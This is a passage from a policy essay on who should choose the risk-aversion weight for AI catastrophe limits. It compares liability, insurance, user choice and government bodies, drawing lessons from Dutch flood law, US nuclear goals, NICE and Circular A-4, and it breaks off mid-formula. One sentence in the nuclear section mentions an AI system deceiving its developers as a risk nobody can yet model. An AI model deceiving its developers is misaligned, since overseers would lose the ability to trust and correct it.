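A government may itself want a lenient number, for reasons such as military advantage or economic growth. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that, without public risk thresholds, AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own, and have justified lax ones by talking of an arms race with China. They mostly blame the technologists, but their examples show officials going along with them. Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The US Department of Defense set up a task force to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use, which ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

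Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the decision to others, and he saw experts in decision-making positions as a sign of autocracy. He also associated autocracy with counting harm in simple proportion to its expected value (a weight of 1), which makes the decision "rather automatic".

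The association seems too quick, since a democracy could debate the matter and choose 1. Starr's division of labour is more useful. It explains why Khlaaf and Myers West, who distrust the current US approach to military AI, still want the public and its representatives to set the thresholds. They object that democratic institutions have handed that job to others.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder case because the government wanted fewer limits than the company did. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

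Anthropic went to court, claiming that the government was retaliating against it for its speech. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

Neither side was arguing about a risk-aversion parameter, and it's reasonable to think that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what an army may do. But the dispute undermines the assumption that moving a decision from a company to a government makes it more cautious. A department that buys AI has a stake in how strict the limits are, so it shouldn't set them. The limits should also apply to the government's own systems, or the largest customer could ignore them.

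Governments' limited expertise is more of an obstacle to estimating AI risk than to choosing how much weight to give it. OpenAI writes that policymakers have little visibility into how quickly AI is starting to speed up its own development, and that the federal testing body still needs staff, money and secure computers. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split, since companies know what their models can do while governments hold intelligence about who might misuse them. Choosing the weight, however, is a value judgement, and AI engineers have no special authority over it. Officials do need to understand what benefits would be lost under a stricter setting, but experts can tell them that without making the decision for them.

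The objection about people without a vote is more serious. Koessler and colleagues note that companies offer AI systems globally and that the harm could occur anywhere. Seger and colleagues point out that existing democratic institutions extend only to the borders of democracies. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If an accident killed the same share of people in every country and a US regulator counted only American deaths, it would count 4% of the harm at a weight of 1, and only about 2% at a weight of 1.2. Raising the weight is meant to express more concern about catastrophe, but it would also increase the share of the harm that the regulator leaves out.

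People not yet born can't vote in any country, but an accident that crippled civilisation would hurt them too. A government can choose to count both foreigners and future people when it adds up the deaths, and it should say whether it has. Companies aren't accountable to future people either, though they could lose foreign customers.

Voters don't seem eager to put national governments in charge. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. Voters were significantly warier of national governments than experts. More than half of each group preferred international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies, which leaves less than a quarter of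 voters for national governments.

These results suggest that many people want the choice made by a body whose reach extends beyond one country, and they are hard to read as support for leaving it with companies. But the question covered managing risk in general, which includes inspections and emergency responses as well as setting limits, and it wasn't directly about trust. The expert sample may also be unusual, since only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues took part.

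### Liability, insurance and user choice

A government might make companies pay for the damage they cause instead of setting the parameter itself. A company that had to compensate every victim in full would have to take every harm into account.

Liability works badly once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Take a company worth $100 billion whose system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. The company can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected bill is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected damage. If the possible damage doubled, the expected bill would stay the same. For very large accidents, liability therefore gives companies a reason to be catastrophe accepting.

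The law may also fail to hold whoever chose the risky setting responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled one automatic braking system and used another that delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. The delay was a choice about risk because it traded some safety for fewer unnecessary stops. Prosecutors charged only the test driver, who took a plea deal. Criminal charges work differently from claims for compensation, but a company that hopes someone else will take the blame has less reason to choose its settings carefully.

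Insurance could help. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to fit new roofs, and hope that insurers could push AI companies toward safer practices in the same way. They represent a company's view of an investment with this formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of the possible returns, and λ (lambda) is the company's own aversion to risk. Suppose a new AI product has an expected return of $50 million and a spread of $200 million. At λ = 0.1 the product is worth $30 million to the company, but at λ = 0.3 it is worth minus $10 million, so the company should drop it.

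So markets already contain a risk-aversion parameter, but it is the wrong one for this purpose because X is the company's own return, and harm to outsiders counts only if someone adds it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also observe that λ tends to be low when enthusiasm for AI is high. Insurers can correct for some of this by charging more for riskier systems, but they base premiums on what they might have to pay out, so if a policy has a cap, damage above it doesn't affect the premium.

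Insurers also rely on their customers not all claiming at once. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that many businesses now depend on the same underlying AI models, so one fault could spread across whole industries. They don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

Users could choose their own level of risk aversion where they alone bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to retirement saving. One US investment firm offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios, with hypothetical worst losses of 14%, 32% and 44%, and savers pick the one whose risk they can accept. An AI assistant that manages someone's savings could offer a similar menu. A self-driving car shouldn't let its owner choose to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, because that would endanger other people.

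### Whose attitude to risk should count

A government that takes over the choice still has to decide whose attitude to risk the parameter should reflect. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls a version of this the moral proxy problem. An AI system that isn't morally responsible for its own choices acts on behalf of some human, but it's often unclear which one. It could be the user, the person whose job the system has taken over, or a designer or regulator who controls thousands of such systems.

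Thoma imagines an AI system that runs a rescue centre and can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. A risk-neutral system would always choose the second, because the expected number of lives saved is higher, at 1.5. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

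Playing safe seems unreasonable, however, to someone who sets the policy for 100 such decisions. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Her other example involves a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian who might stumble into the road. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

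Thoma concludes that a system acting for an individual may need to be cautious, whereas one acting for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each case. Designers usually tell AI systems to maximise the expected value of some goal, so she thinks they have tacitly adopted the regulator's perspective.

The number of cases needed depends on how much better the gamble is. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, or 1.02 lives in expectation. Over 100 calls, that gamble would save fewer people than the safe policy nearly half the time. It would take about 27,000 calls to be 99% sure of saving more. A national regulator might oversee that many decisions, but a single hospital probably wouldn't.

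The more important limit is that Thoma assumes the cases are independent, but copies of one AI model share its flaws. If all 100 rescue gambles depend on the same hidden fact, such as whether the model reads a certain kind of map correctly, the policy saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. Repeating the decision then doesn't spread the risk, and the regulator faces one large gamble much like the coordinator's small one. Thoma's argument therefore supports a weight of 1 for ordinary, separate accidents, but it gives little guidance about failures that happen everywhere at once, which matter most here.

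One drawback of control by regulators, as Thoma points out, is that it would let governments or companies impose a single answer where reasonable people disagree and where individuals used to decide for themselves. Users might have to live with the outcomes of choices they would never have made. This is a good reason to leave people free to choose when only their own interests are at stake.

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, make a similar distinction. They suggest that an AI system that represents someone, such as by writing their emails, should copy that person's attitude to risk. For a system that is more like a tool, developers could set the attitude themselves or offer a few options. They would also let developers rule out reckless settings, and they think developers' own attitudes deserve some weight, because developers share responsibility for what their systems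 do. That responsibility gives a company a reason to be stricter than the law requires, but it is a poor reason to let a company be more lenient, because the people who might die share none of its profits.

### When a government can spread the losses

Economists have another argument that governments should be risk-neutral. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can ignore the riskiness of a public investment if it spreads the gains and losses over enough taxpayers.

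Suppose a public project is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion. Few individuals could afford that gamble, but if 100 million taxpayers share it, each gains or loses only $10. The amount someone would pay to avoid a small gamble grows roughly with the square of the stake. If n people share the gamble, each stake falls to 1/n of the original, and the amount each person would pay falls to 1/n². The total cost of risk across all n people is therefore 1/n of the original. With 100 million taxpayers, that total is close to zero, so only the project's expected value matters.

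The argument applies only to losses that people can divide. Taxpayers can share a bill for $1 billion, but they can't each take a small fraction of 10,000 deaths. They can share the risk beforehand. In a country of 100 million people, an accident with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 of them gives each person a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of dying from it. But if the accident happens, 10,000 people die and the rest can't take over any part of that loss. Arrow and Lind accepted that where individuals bear the costs of a public project themselves, the government should take their aversion to risk into account.

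Some losses also hit everyone in full. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the power grid for months, a larger population would mean more victims without reducing anyone's share of the loss. The attack would also wreck the economy that was supposed to pay for the damage. Arrow and Lind's result requires the project's returns to be unrelated to how the rest of the economy is doing, and a national catastrophe severely violates that condition.

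This removes one reason for thinking that a government's weight has to be 1, but it doesn't show that the weight should be above 1, which is still a value judgement.

### When a society may be cautious

The philosopher Lara Buchak has done the most to defend caution as a reasonable attitude. Her theory allows for people like Nate and Kate, who agree about the outcomes and the odds but not about the risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, a simple version of her formula is

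value = worse outcome + p² × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the chance of the better outcome. Expected value would use p instead of p². Squaring it makes an uncertain improvement count for less.

In Thoma's rescue example, the single gamble is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the one life the team can save for certain. With 100 independent gambles, many totals are possible, and the same squaring rule values the policy at the average of the lower of two random tries, or about 141 lives, compared with 100 for the safe policy. If all 100 gambles depend on one hidden fact, the value drops to 0.25 × 300 = 75 lives, which is again less than the safe policy's value.

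One attitude to risk thus gives all three answers. The coordinator and the regulator can be equally cautious and still reach different answers, because they face different gambles. A regulator can consistently go by expected value for thousands of separate small risks and be averse to a fault that all the systems share.

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak also thinks that when we choose for another person, we should assume they have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise. She infers that, for a group, we should go by the most cautious of its reasonable members. In her example, a driver finds that the seatbelts in the back of a shared car are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late.

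Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats exposing people to a loss as worse than denying them a gain, which already assumes a kind of risk aversion. A client whose financial adviser is too timid also loses the chance of a better retirement.

The principle has further problems when a whole society applies it. In the seatbelt example, the safe choice takes a few extra minutes. With options X and Y, avoiding the small chance of 10,000 deaths means four more deaths a year on average, so it isn't obvious which choice is safer. Buchak's rule would also let the most cautious reasonable person in the country set the weight for everyone, so the result depends heavily on which weights count as reasonable. If reasonable weights ran up to 1.5, the harm of option Y would count as 100 deaths a year instead of 1, even if almost everyone preferred a weight near 1.

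Her principle looks most convincing where delay does little damage and the harm to be avoided would be irreversible. Where caution itself leads to deaths, a society can still choose to be risk-averse, but it needs an argument that the people who lose out could accept.

### Three powers a government could hold

"Letting the government choose" could mean several things. A government could set a ceiling on the risk and leave companies free to be more careful. It could set the exact number every company must use. Or it could require each company to publish its own number.

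To see the difference, suppose the government picks 1 in 100,000 as the right yearly chance of the accident, and each of the three companies from earlier takes as much risk as it is allowed and willing to take.

| What the government does | Company A | Company B | Company C | Chance of an accident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a public statement | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 950 |
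| Sets a ceiling | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 48,000 |
| Sets the exact number | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |

Requiring a statement demands the least expertise from the government, and it would let customers, insurers and journalists compare companies. It wouldn't make company A safer unless one of those groups reacted. The number would also have to be mandatory, because a company that faces fines for breaking its own commitments will otherwise keep them vague. OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to this option, though it would require an explanation but not a number.

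An exact number gives the most consistency. It suits decisions that a government makes itself, such as which AI systems to buy for hospitals. If the government imposed the number on companies, company C's investors could use it to argue for less caution, which is why the last row is worse than the one above it. Officials would also have to be right about both the benefits and the risks of each system, since a weight is useful only for comparing the two.

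The arguments for public choice best support a ceiling. It protects outsiders from the most lenient company, and it still works if officials know less than developers, as long as someone independent can check the risk estimates. Setting ceilings for accidents of different sizes would also mean publicly choosing how much weight to give larger accidents relative to smaller ones. While the estimates remain poor, Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. Crossing one might trigger a notice to the regulator or further tests.

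However, a ceiling for each company doesn't limit the total risk. If 30 companies each ran a system at the 1 in 100,000 limit, the yearly chance of an accident would be about 1 in 3,300. The government would have to tighten the ceiling as more companies entered the market, or set a limit for the whole industry and decide how to divide it.

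## Choosing the public body: how other fields assigned the decision

A particular body has to set the ceiling. A parliament could write the number into law, a minister could decide it, an independent agency could adopt it, or a standards committee like those working on the EU AI Act could set it in a technical document. These bodies differ in how easily voters can hold them to account, how easily they can change the number later, and how much they know about the technology.

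Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies have to show that they meet it, and inspectors check. AI developers mostly define the acceptable level themselves and show that they meet it, with little outside checking.

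Nuclear regulators set acceptable risk in different ways. According to Behrens and Özcan, the US regulator wants operators to keep the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000, while the French limit is ten times stricter. Britain's regulator relies less on fixed figures. It judges each plant separately and asks the operator to show that any further precaution would cost far too much for the risk it removes. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes international standards, but many aren't binding, and they leave the figures to national authorities. People in neighboring countries have no vote on these decisions, even though fallout could reach them.

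Behrens and Özcan deliberately picked industries with well-developed risk management, which weakens the common pattern as evidence. The pattern also doesn't show where an agency should get its number. The histories of four numbers are more helpful there, since each number came under pressure at some point.

### Dutch flood defence: a parliament

In February 1953 a storm surge flooded about 2,000 square kilometres of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government immediately set up the Delta Commission to prevent another such disaster. Until then, the Dutch had raised their levees to match the highest water level recorded nearby, as the Expertise Network for Flood Protection explains in *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016). The commission proposed choosing an acceptable probability first and building to match it. In the west of the country, it recommended levees that could withstand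 any water level with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000. Other areas got less strict standards.

The commission justified its figures with a calculation that the mathematician David van Dantzig did for it, comparing the cost of stronger levees with the flood damage they would prevent. Suppose a flood would cause €20 billion of damage, and each halving of its yearly chance adds €3 million a year in levee work. Going from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 cuts the expected damage from €10 million to €5 million a year, which is worth the extra €3 million. The next halving would save only €2.5 million a year, so the planner should stop at 1 in 4,000. If the flood would cause €40 billion of damage, the planner should go one step further, to 1 in 8,000.

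This planner is risk-neutral, since doubling the damage halves the permitted probability, as a weight of 1 implies. A stricter limit for the crowded west therefore doesn't indicate catastrophe aversion, and anyone who copies the Dutch approach for AI should check whether they are copying risk neutrality or catastrophe aversion.

Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958 to start the building work, and later put the standards themselves into law. In 1993 and 1995 the rivers rose so high that nobody could guarantee the levees would hold, and in 1995 the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. The government responded by strengthening levees and giving the rivers more room, rather than deciding that the standards had been too ambitious.

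The old standards had a technical flaw, however, because they set the water level a levee had to withstand but largely left out the levee's strength. A levee could be high enough and still collapse because the soil under it was weak. The water level stood in for the risk of flooding, much as a capability threshold stands in for the risk from an AI model. In 1996, experts already envisaged a switch to standards based on the probability of flooding itself, but it took effect only in 2017.

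According to the Delta Programme, which had worked on the proposal for new flood standards since 2010, a consortium of research institutes, universities, consultants and the responsible ministry calculated the economically best level of protection. The House of Representatives adopted the bill to amend the Water Act on 7 July 2016. At a minimum, the standards require that nobody living behind a main flood defence face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. They are stricter where a flood could kill large groups of people, cause major economic damage or knock out vital infrastructure.

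The base level would not be enough by itself. If a million people each face exactly that risk, an average of ten of them die each year. That average could come from ten accidents a year that each kill one person, or from one flood that kills 10,000 people about once in 1,000 years. A limit on individual risk treats the two alike, so a country that cares about the difference needs a second limit.

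The Expertise Network for Flood Protection, which gives technical advice, says calculation can't determine how safe is safe enough, which it calls "an eminently societal and political issue". The technical work comes before and after the political decision. Regional water authorities, which have elected boards and raise their own taxes, manage most of the defences. Every twelve years they must report on whether the defences meet the standards, and the results go to parliament. Central government, which sets the standards, pays half the cost when a levee needs strengthening.

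The Water Act set the figures in law. The Environment and Planning Act, which took over much of the Water Act in 2024, leaves them to a government decree, which is easier to change than an act of parliament.

AI differs from Dutch floods in several ways. The people behind a levee pay for it, benefit from it and could drown if it failed, whereas an AI company's customers and its possible victims may live on different continents. The Dutch have about a century of measured water levels and still have to extrapolate a long way to estimate a 1 in 10,000 event, while AI has no comparable record. The Dutch also got their standards only after a flood killed 1,836 people. Behrens and Özcan point out that American dam safety followed the same course, with a law in 1978 after several dams had failed.

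### The US nuclear safety goals: an independent agency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for fixed terms. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission set out to define how safe a nuclear plant should be. It published draft goals for public comment in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, in August 1986.

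The statement contains two numerical objectives. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first objective comes to a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

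This justification is quite different from the Dutch one. The commission compared the risk with risks that people already live with and chose a fraction small enough for neighbours to ignore, without asking how much it would cost to make plants safer. The comparison is easy to explain, but it doesn't show that 0.1% is better than 1% or 0.01%.

The objectives also contain no catastrophe aversion. Both concern the average risk to one person, so a plant beside a village and a plant beside a city could do equally well on them. An accident near the city would kill many more people, and even a risk-neutral regulator would take that into account.

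Engineers can't design a pump to meet a fraction of the national accident rate, so the NRC also uses figures for the plant itself, such as the 1 in 10,000 limit on core damage. Behrens and Özcan report another limit, of 1 in a million a year, on a large release of radioactive material. With about 100 reactors each at the core-damage limit, the country could expect about one damaged core every 100 years.

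The commission adopted the goals as aims, not binding rules, and three commissioners could have voted to change them. But the goals survived the Fukushima accident in 2011 and several changes of president. The more recent pressure has been on the agency as a whole. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and speed up licensing. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, whose fixed terms protect the agency only as long as presidents respect them or courts enforce them.

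Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than flood defence does, since private companies run the plants and outsiders bear much of the danger. But the NRC can refuse a licence, which gives companies a reason to follow its numbers even when they are only aims. A body that could only recommend precautions, such as the one in OpenAI's proposal, would have much less power to make companies follow a number. Engineers can also analyse a meltdown as a combination of failures in pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which have service records. Nobody can yet do this convincingly for an AI system that deceives its developers.

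### The NICE threshold: from an agency to a minister

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their price to England's National Health Service. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well they live. One QALY is a year in full health. NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold is roughly the highest price it will accept for one more QALY. Like a risk-aversion parameter, the threshold is a value judgement expressed as a number, and changing it reverses decisions about particular products.

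According to an impact assessment by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), NICE had no explicit threshold when it started work in 1999. In 2004 it formally adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected what its committees had been accepting. Stating the range made it easier to see and criticise, though the committees' past habits are a weak justification for it.

The range then stayed the same for more than twenty years. British prices rose by well over half in that time, so the threshold became stricter in real terms without anyone deciding that it should. NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for very rare diseases.

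The pressure for change came from outside the health service. The Pharmacist's *Ministers to be granted power to set NICE cost thresholds* reports that the government announced the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States. The new range of £25,000 to £35,000 raises the lower end by 25% and the upper end by 17%. NICE thought the change could let it approve three to five more medicines a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026).

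NICE had set the old range itself, but it said it could not bring in the new one until the health secretary told it to, and ministers had no power to give that instruction. After announcing the new range, the government opened a five-week consultation on 9 December 2025 on giving ministers that power. It put the amending regulations before Parliament on 3 March 2026, and they were due to take effect on 24 March (DHSC, 2026). NICE was using the new range by early April (NICE, 2026).

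The government argues in DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. NICE would keep control of its other methods, such as how it assesses the evidence. NICE agrees that the elected government should decide overall spending. The government's argument about who should decide is a good one, and much the same division between value judgements and technical estimates applies to the weight.

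Ministers' use of the argument is less convincing. They also removed NICE's duty to consult when a change in its methods follows from a minister's order, although 76% of the 203 people and organisations who responded opposed this. DHSC argued that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the government. That explains why NICE shouldn't run the consultation, but not why nobody should have to. The government promised only to engage with interested parties "as appropriate" before using the power again.

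The consultation also asked whether the new power should be limited to the standard threshold, and 57% disagreed. Many of them wanted ministers to have no such power, while others, including a lot of businesses, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The question was a poor one because it put people with opposite views into the same percentage. Anyone who consults the public on an AI limit should ask separately whether a body should have the power and how far that power should extend.

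A higher threshold benefits some people and harms others. Suppose the health service spends £35 million on a new drug at £35,000 per QALY, gaining 1,000 QALYs. If the same money would have bought QALYs elsewhere at £20,000 each, other patients lose 1,750. The manufacturer and the patients waiting for the drug know what they could gain, but the patients who lose out will probably never know. The responses were split in a similar way. DHSC reports that 89% of businesses wanted the ministers' power to cover all NICE guidance that recommends health spending, compared with 6 of the 47 people who gave their personal views.

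An AI regulator would be in much the same position as NICE. NICE judges a steady stream of new products from large international companies, and the people who would benefit from a looser limit are better organised than the people it would harm. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so another country's limit on AI risk could plausibly become a bargaining point in trade talks too. A minister who can change the limit with a letter has more to offer in such talks than one who needs a vote in parliament.

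### Circular A-4: a White House office

US agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes the guidance they follow, Circular A-4. Of the four cases, the circular comes closest to dealing with the weight directly, because it covers whether agencies should be risk-neutral.

OMB has repeatedly changed its position on risk aversion. Under guidance from 1996, agencies were to take people's aversion to risk into account. The 2003 circular treated risk neutrality as generally appropriate. The 2023 version dropped that presumption and, as OMB (2023) explained, largely restored the 1996 approach. In 2025 the government returned to the 2003 version.

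Under the 2023 version, agencies would convert uncertain costs and benefits into certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that someone would consider as good or as bad as the gamble. Suppose a household with $50,000 a year to spend has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $40,000 of it. The expected loss is $400, but the household might pay much more than that to eliminate the risk, because the loss would take money it needs for food and rent.

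How much more depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. OMB's main estimate, based on 1,636 estimates from 158 studies, was 1.4, which means that a 1% rise in income makes an extra dollar worth about 1.4% less. OMB's purpose was to give more weight to benefits for poorer people, but in standard theory the same figure also measures aversion to risk. At 1.4, the household would pay about $1,100 to remove the risk. Researchers who used only data on individuals and households got 1.8, at which the household would pay about $1,600, so someone still has to decide which studies to count.

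This is aversion to one's own large losses, which is different from catastrophe aversion. If 10,000 households each lose $40,000, the method gives the same total whether the losses come from one disaster or 10,000 separate accidents. An agency could have fully complied with the 2023 circular and still used a weight of 1 for deaths.

Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, objected that regulation affects large populations, so the average outcome is what matters. OMB agreed where the effects on each person are small, but replied that some regulations protect particular people from very large losses. Industry groups argued that OMB could just as easily have assumed that people seek risks. OMB answered that both economic theory and most of the evidence support risk aversion. Other commenters called certainty equivalents highly impractical, and OMB responded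 by adding the mathematics to the final text.

The 2023 revision did less to address catastrophes specifically. The forum post *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* welcomed the draft's emphasis on how a catastrophe would affect future generations. The draft also offered break-even analysis for cases where nobody can estimate the probability well. If a rule costs $100 million a year and might prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 10,000. Officials can then discuss whether a reduction that large is plausible. LawAI (2023), a legal research group, still wanted OMB to widen the analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future.

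Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, had already proposed adding guidance on catastrophic risks. He wanted agencies to estimate the probabilities and also explain their reasoning in words, because a tiny change in a very small probability can reverse the result. He also pointed out that the circular covers only formal rulemaking. It would not apply to an army that buys an AI system, or to a company that releases one when no rule prevents it.

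To build support for the revision, OMB took public comments, receiving 4,498, and had an outside contractor recruit nine expert reviewers. Several of the nine supported dropping the presumption of risk neutrality, and the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) shows that the final text kept this change. But the revision also changed discount rates, let agencies weight benefits by income, and specified when they should count effects on foreigners. Blomquist, one of the reviewers, thought the nine mostly agreed in their reports that several of the controversial changes were ill-advised.

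Dudley (2023) warned that the circular might not last if people came to see it as favoring the administration's own policies. According to the economist Kenkel, the next administration issued an executive order that rescinded the 2023 version and reinstated the one from 2003. Robinson, a Harvard researcher, dates this to January 2025. Agencies had been due to apply the 2023 version to all their final rules from the first of that month. In an April memo, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), OMB's director revoked the 2023 version of a sister circular on federal programmes "effective immediately" and reinstated guidance from 1992.

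The treatment of risk might have survived if OMB had issued it separately, since it had drawn less criticism than the discount rates. We can't know, because the new administration withdrew everything at once. A government that sets a weight for AI would still be wise to do so in a separate document, rather than alongside half a dozen changes that are more divisive.

### Matching the body to the job

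| Number or rule | Who adopted it | Who can now change it | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood standards | Parliament | The government, by decree | Since 2017 |
| US nuclear safety goals | Five commissioners | A majority of the commissioners | Since 1986 |
| NICE's £20,000 to £30,000 range | NICE | The health secretary | From 2004 to 2026 |
| Circular A-4's 2023 text on risk | OMB | OMB, on the president's orders | From November 2023 to January 2025 |

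How long a number lasts seems to depend more on who can revoke it than on its legal rank. The nuclear goals are only a policy statement, from the same country as Circular A-4, but they have lasted about forty years. A new president can replace OMB's director on the first day, but has usually had to wait for NRC commissioners' terms to run out. Four cases are too few to be sure, especially since the Dutch and American political systems differ in many other ways.

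A limit that lasts a long time isn't always a good one. NICE's range stayed the same for two decades while inflation lowered its real value, and the Dutch kept a flawed type of standard for about twenty years after experts had thought of a better one. A law that sets a limit should also set a date for reviewing it. The Dutch twelve-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI, where the leading models change within months.

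New models change the risk estimates but not the weight. A parliament could therefore set the maximum yearly chance of, say, an accident that kills 1,000 people, and leave an agency to decide which tests a model must pass to stay below it. The agency could update the tests every few months without asking parliament to reconsider the limit. The Dutch divide the work this way, setting standards in law and calculation methods in technical guidance. The new arrangement for NICE does the same, except that a minister sets the number.

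Parliaments know little about AI, but they can vote on a proposal from experts, as the Dutch parliament did with one from people who had spent years calculating flood probabilities. An agency may have excellent engineers, but choosing the weight isn't an engineering question, and voters can't remove them. If the agency also makes the risk estimates, it could get round a limit by lowering them, just as a company could, so it's safer for a different body to set the limit. Voters can't remove the members of a standards committee either, and their technical expertise doesn't settle the weight. Industry experts also often do much of the drafting. A committee could reasonably decide how to run a test, but none of the four cases left the number itself to one.

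Ministers are accountable and can act quickly, which could be valuable if a new model turned out to be much more dangerous than expected. But they can loosen a limit as quickly as they can tighten it, as the NICE case shows. One option would be to let a minister tighten an AI limit immediately for a fixed period, such as six months, but require a vote in parliament to loosen it. Companies would object because this favors caution. Parliament could account for that when it set the limit, and could end any temporary tightening it considered an overreaction.

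## Choosing a mathematical form for the limit

A parliament can't vote on a number until someone has written the formula it belongs to. Regulators and economists have mostly used five formulas, and the same number means different things in each. An exponent of 2 on the number of deaths makes an accident that kills 100 people count as 10,000 deaths, while a 2 in an economist's utility function would make it count about the same as 100 separate deaths.

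*Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from Delft University of Technology, describes two systems that are useful for comparing the formulas. One has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a risk-neutral regulator would treat them alike.

### An aversion factor on the harm

The most direct method multiplies the harm of each possible accident by a factor that grows with the accident's size:

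weighted harm = p × N × factor(N)

Plattner (2004), in *An integrative model of natural hazard risk evaluation*, gives this version alongside one that raises the damage to a power. The power version is the exponent rule already applied to options X and Y, and is equivalent to multiplying by N^(a − 1). At a = 1.2, the factor for 100 deaths is 2.5, so the 100-death system scores 0.025 and the one-death system scores 0.01.

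A regulator could also publish a short table of factors for multiplying deaths, such as 1 for accidents with up to ten deaths, 2 for up to 100 and 5 above that. Citizens would find a table easier to discuss than an exponent. But 100 deaths would count as 200 and 101 would count as 505, so companies would have a strong reason to argue that their worst case would kill no more than 100 people.

The factor's main advantage is that everyone can see it. Plattner observes that it is often not obvious whether regulators have built aversion into a limit line, or how much. An analyst can also add up weighted harms across different accidents and compare the total with costs and benefits. But the total doesn't show how much harm is too much, so a regulator who wants a limit still has to set a maximum for the total.

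High exponents also quickly give large accidents an excessive weight. *F-N Criterion lines* starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs per death. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 70 billion francs, and one that kills 1,000 counts as 7 trillion, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj, the paper's author, would rather estimate the indirect damage from large accidents and add it to the harm. That would account for the factual reasons for a high weight, but some people would still find 1,000 deaths in one accident worse than 1,000 separate deaths after counting all the damage.

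### Expected deaths plus a multiple of the spread

The Dutch government's flood advisers, the Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences, proposed a criterion for the whole country:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β

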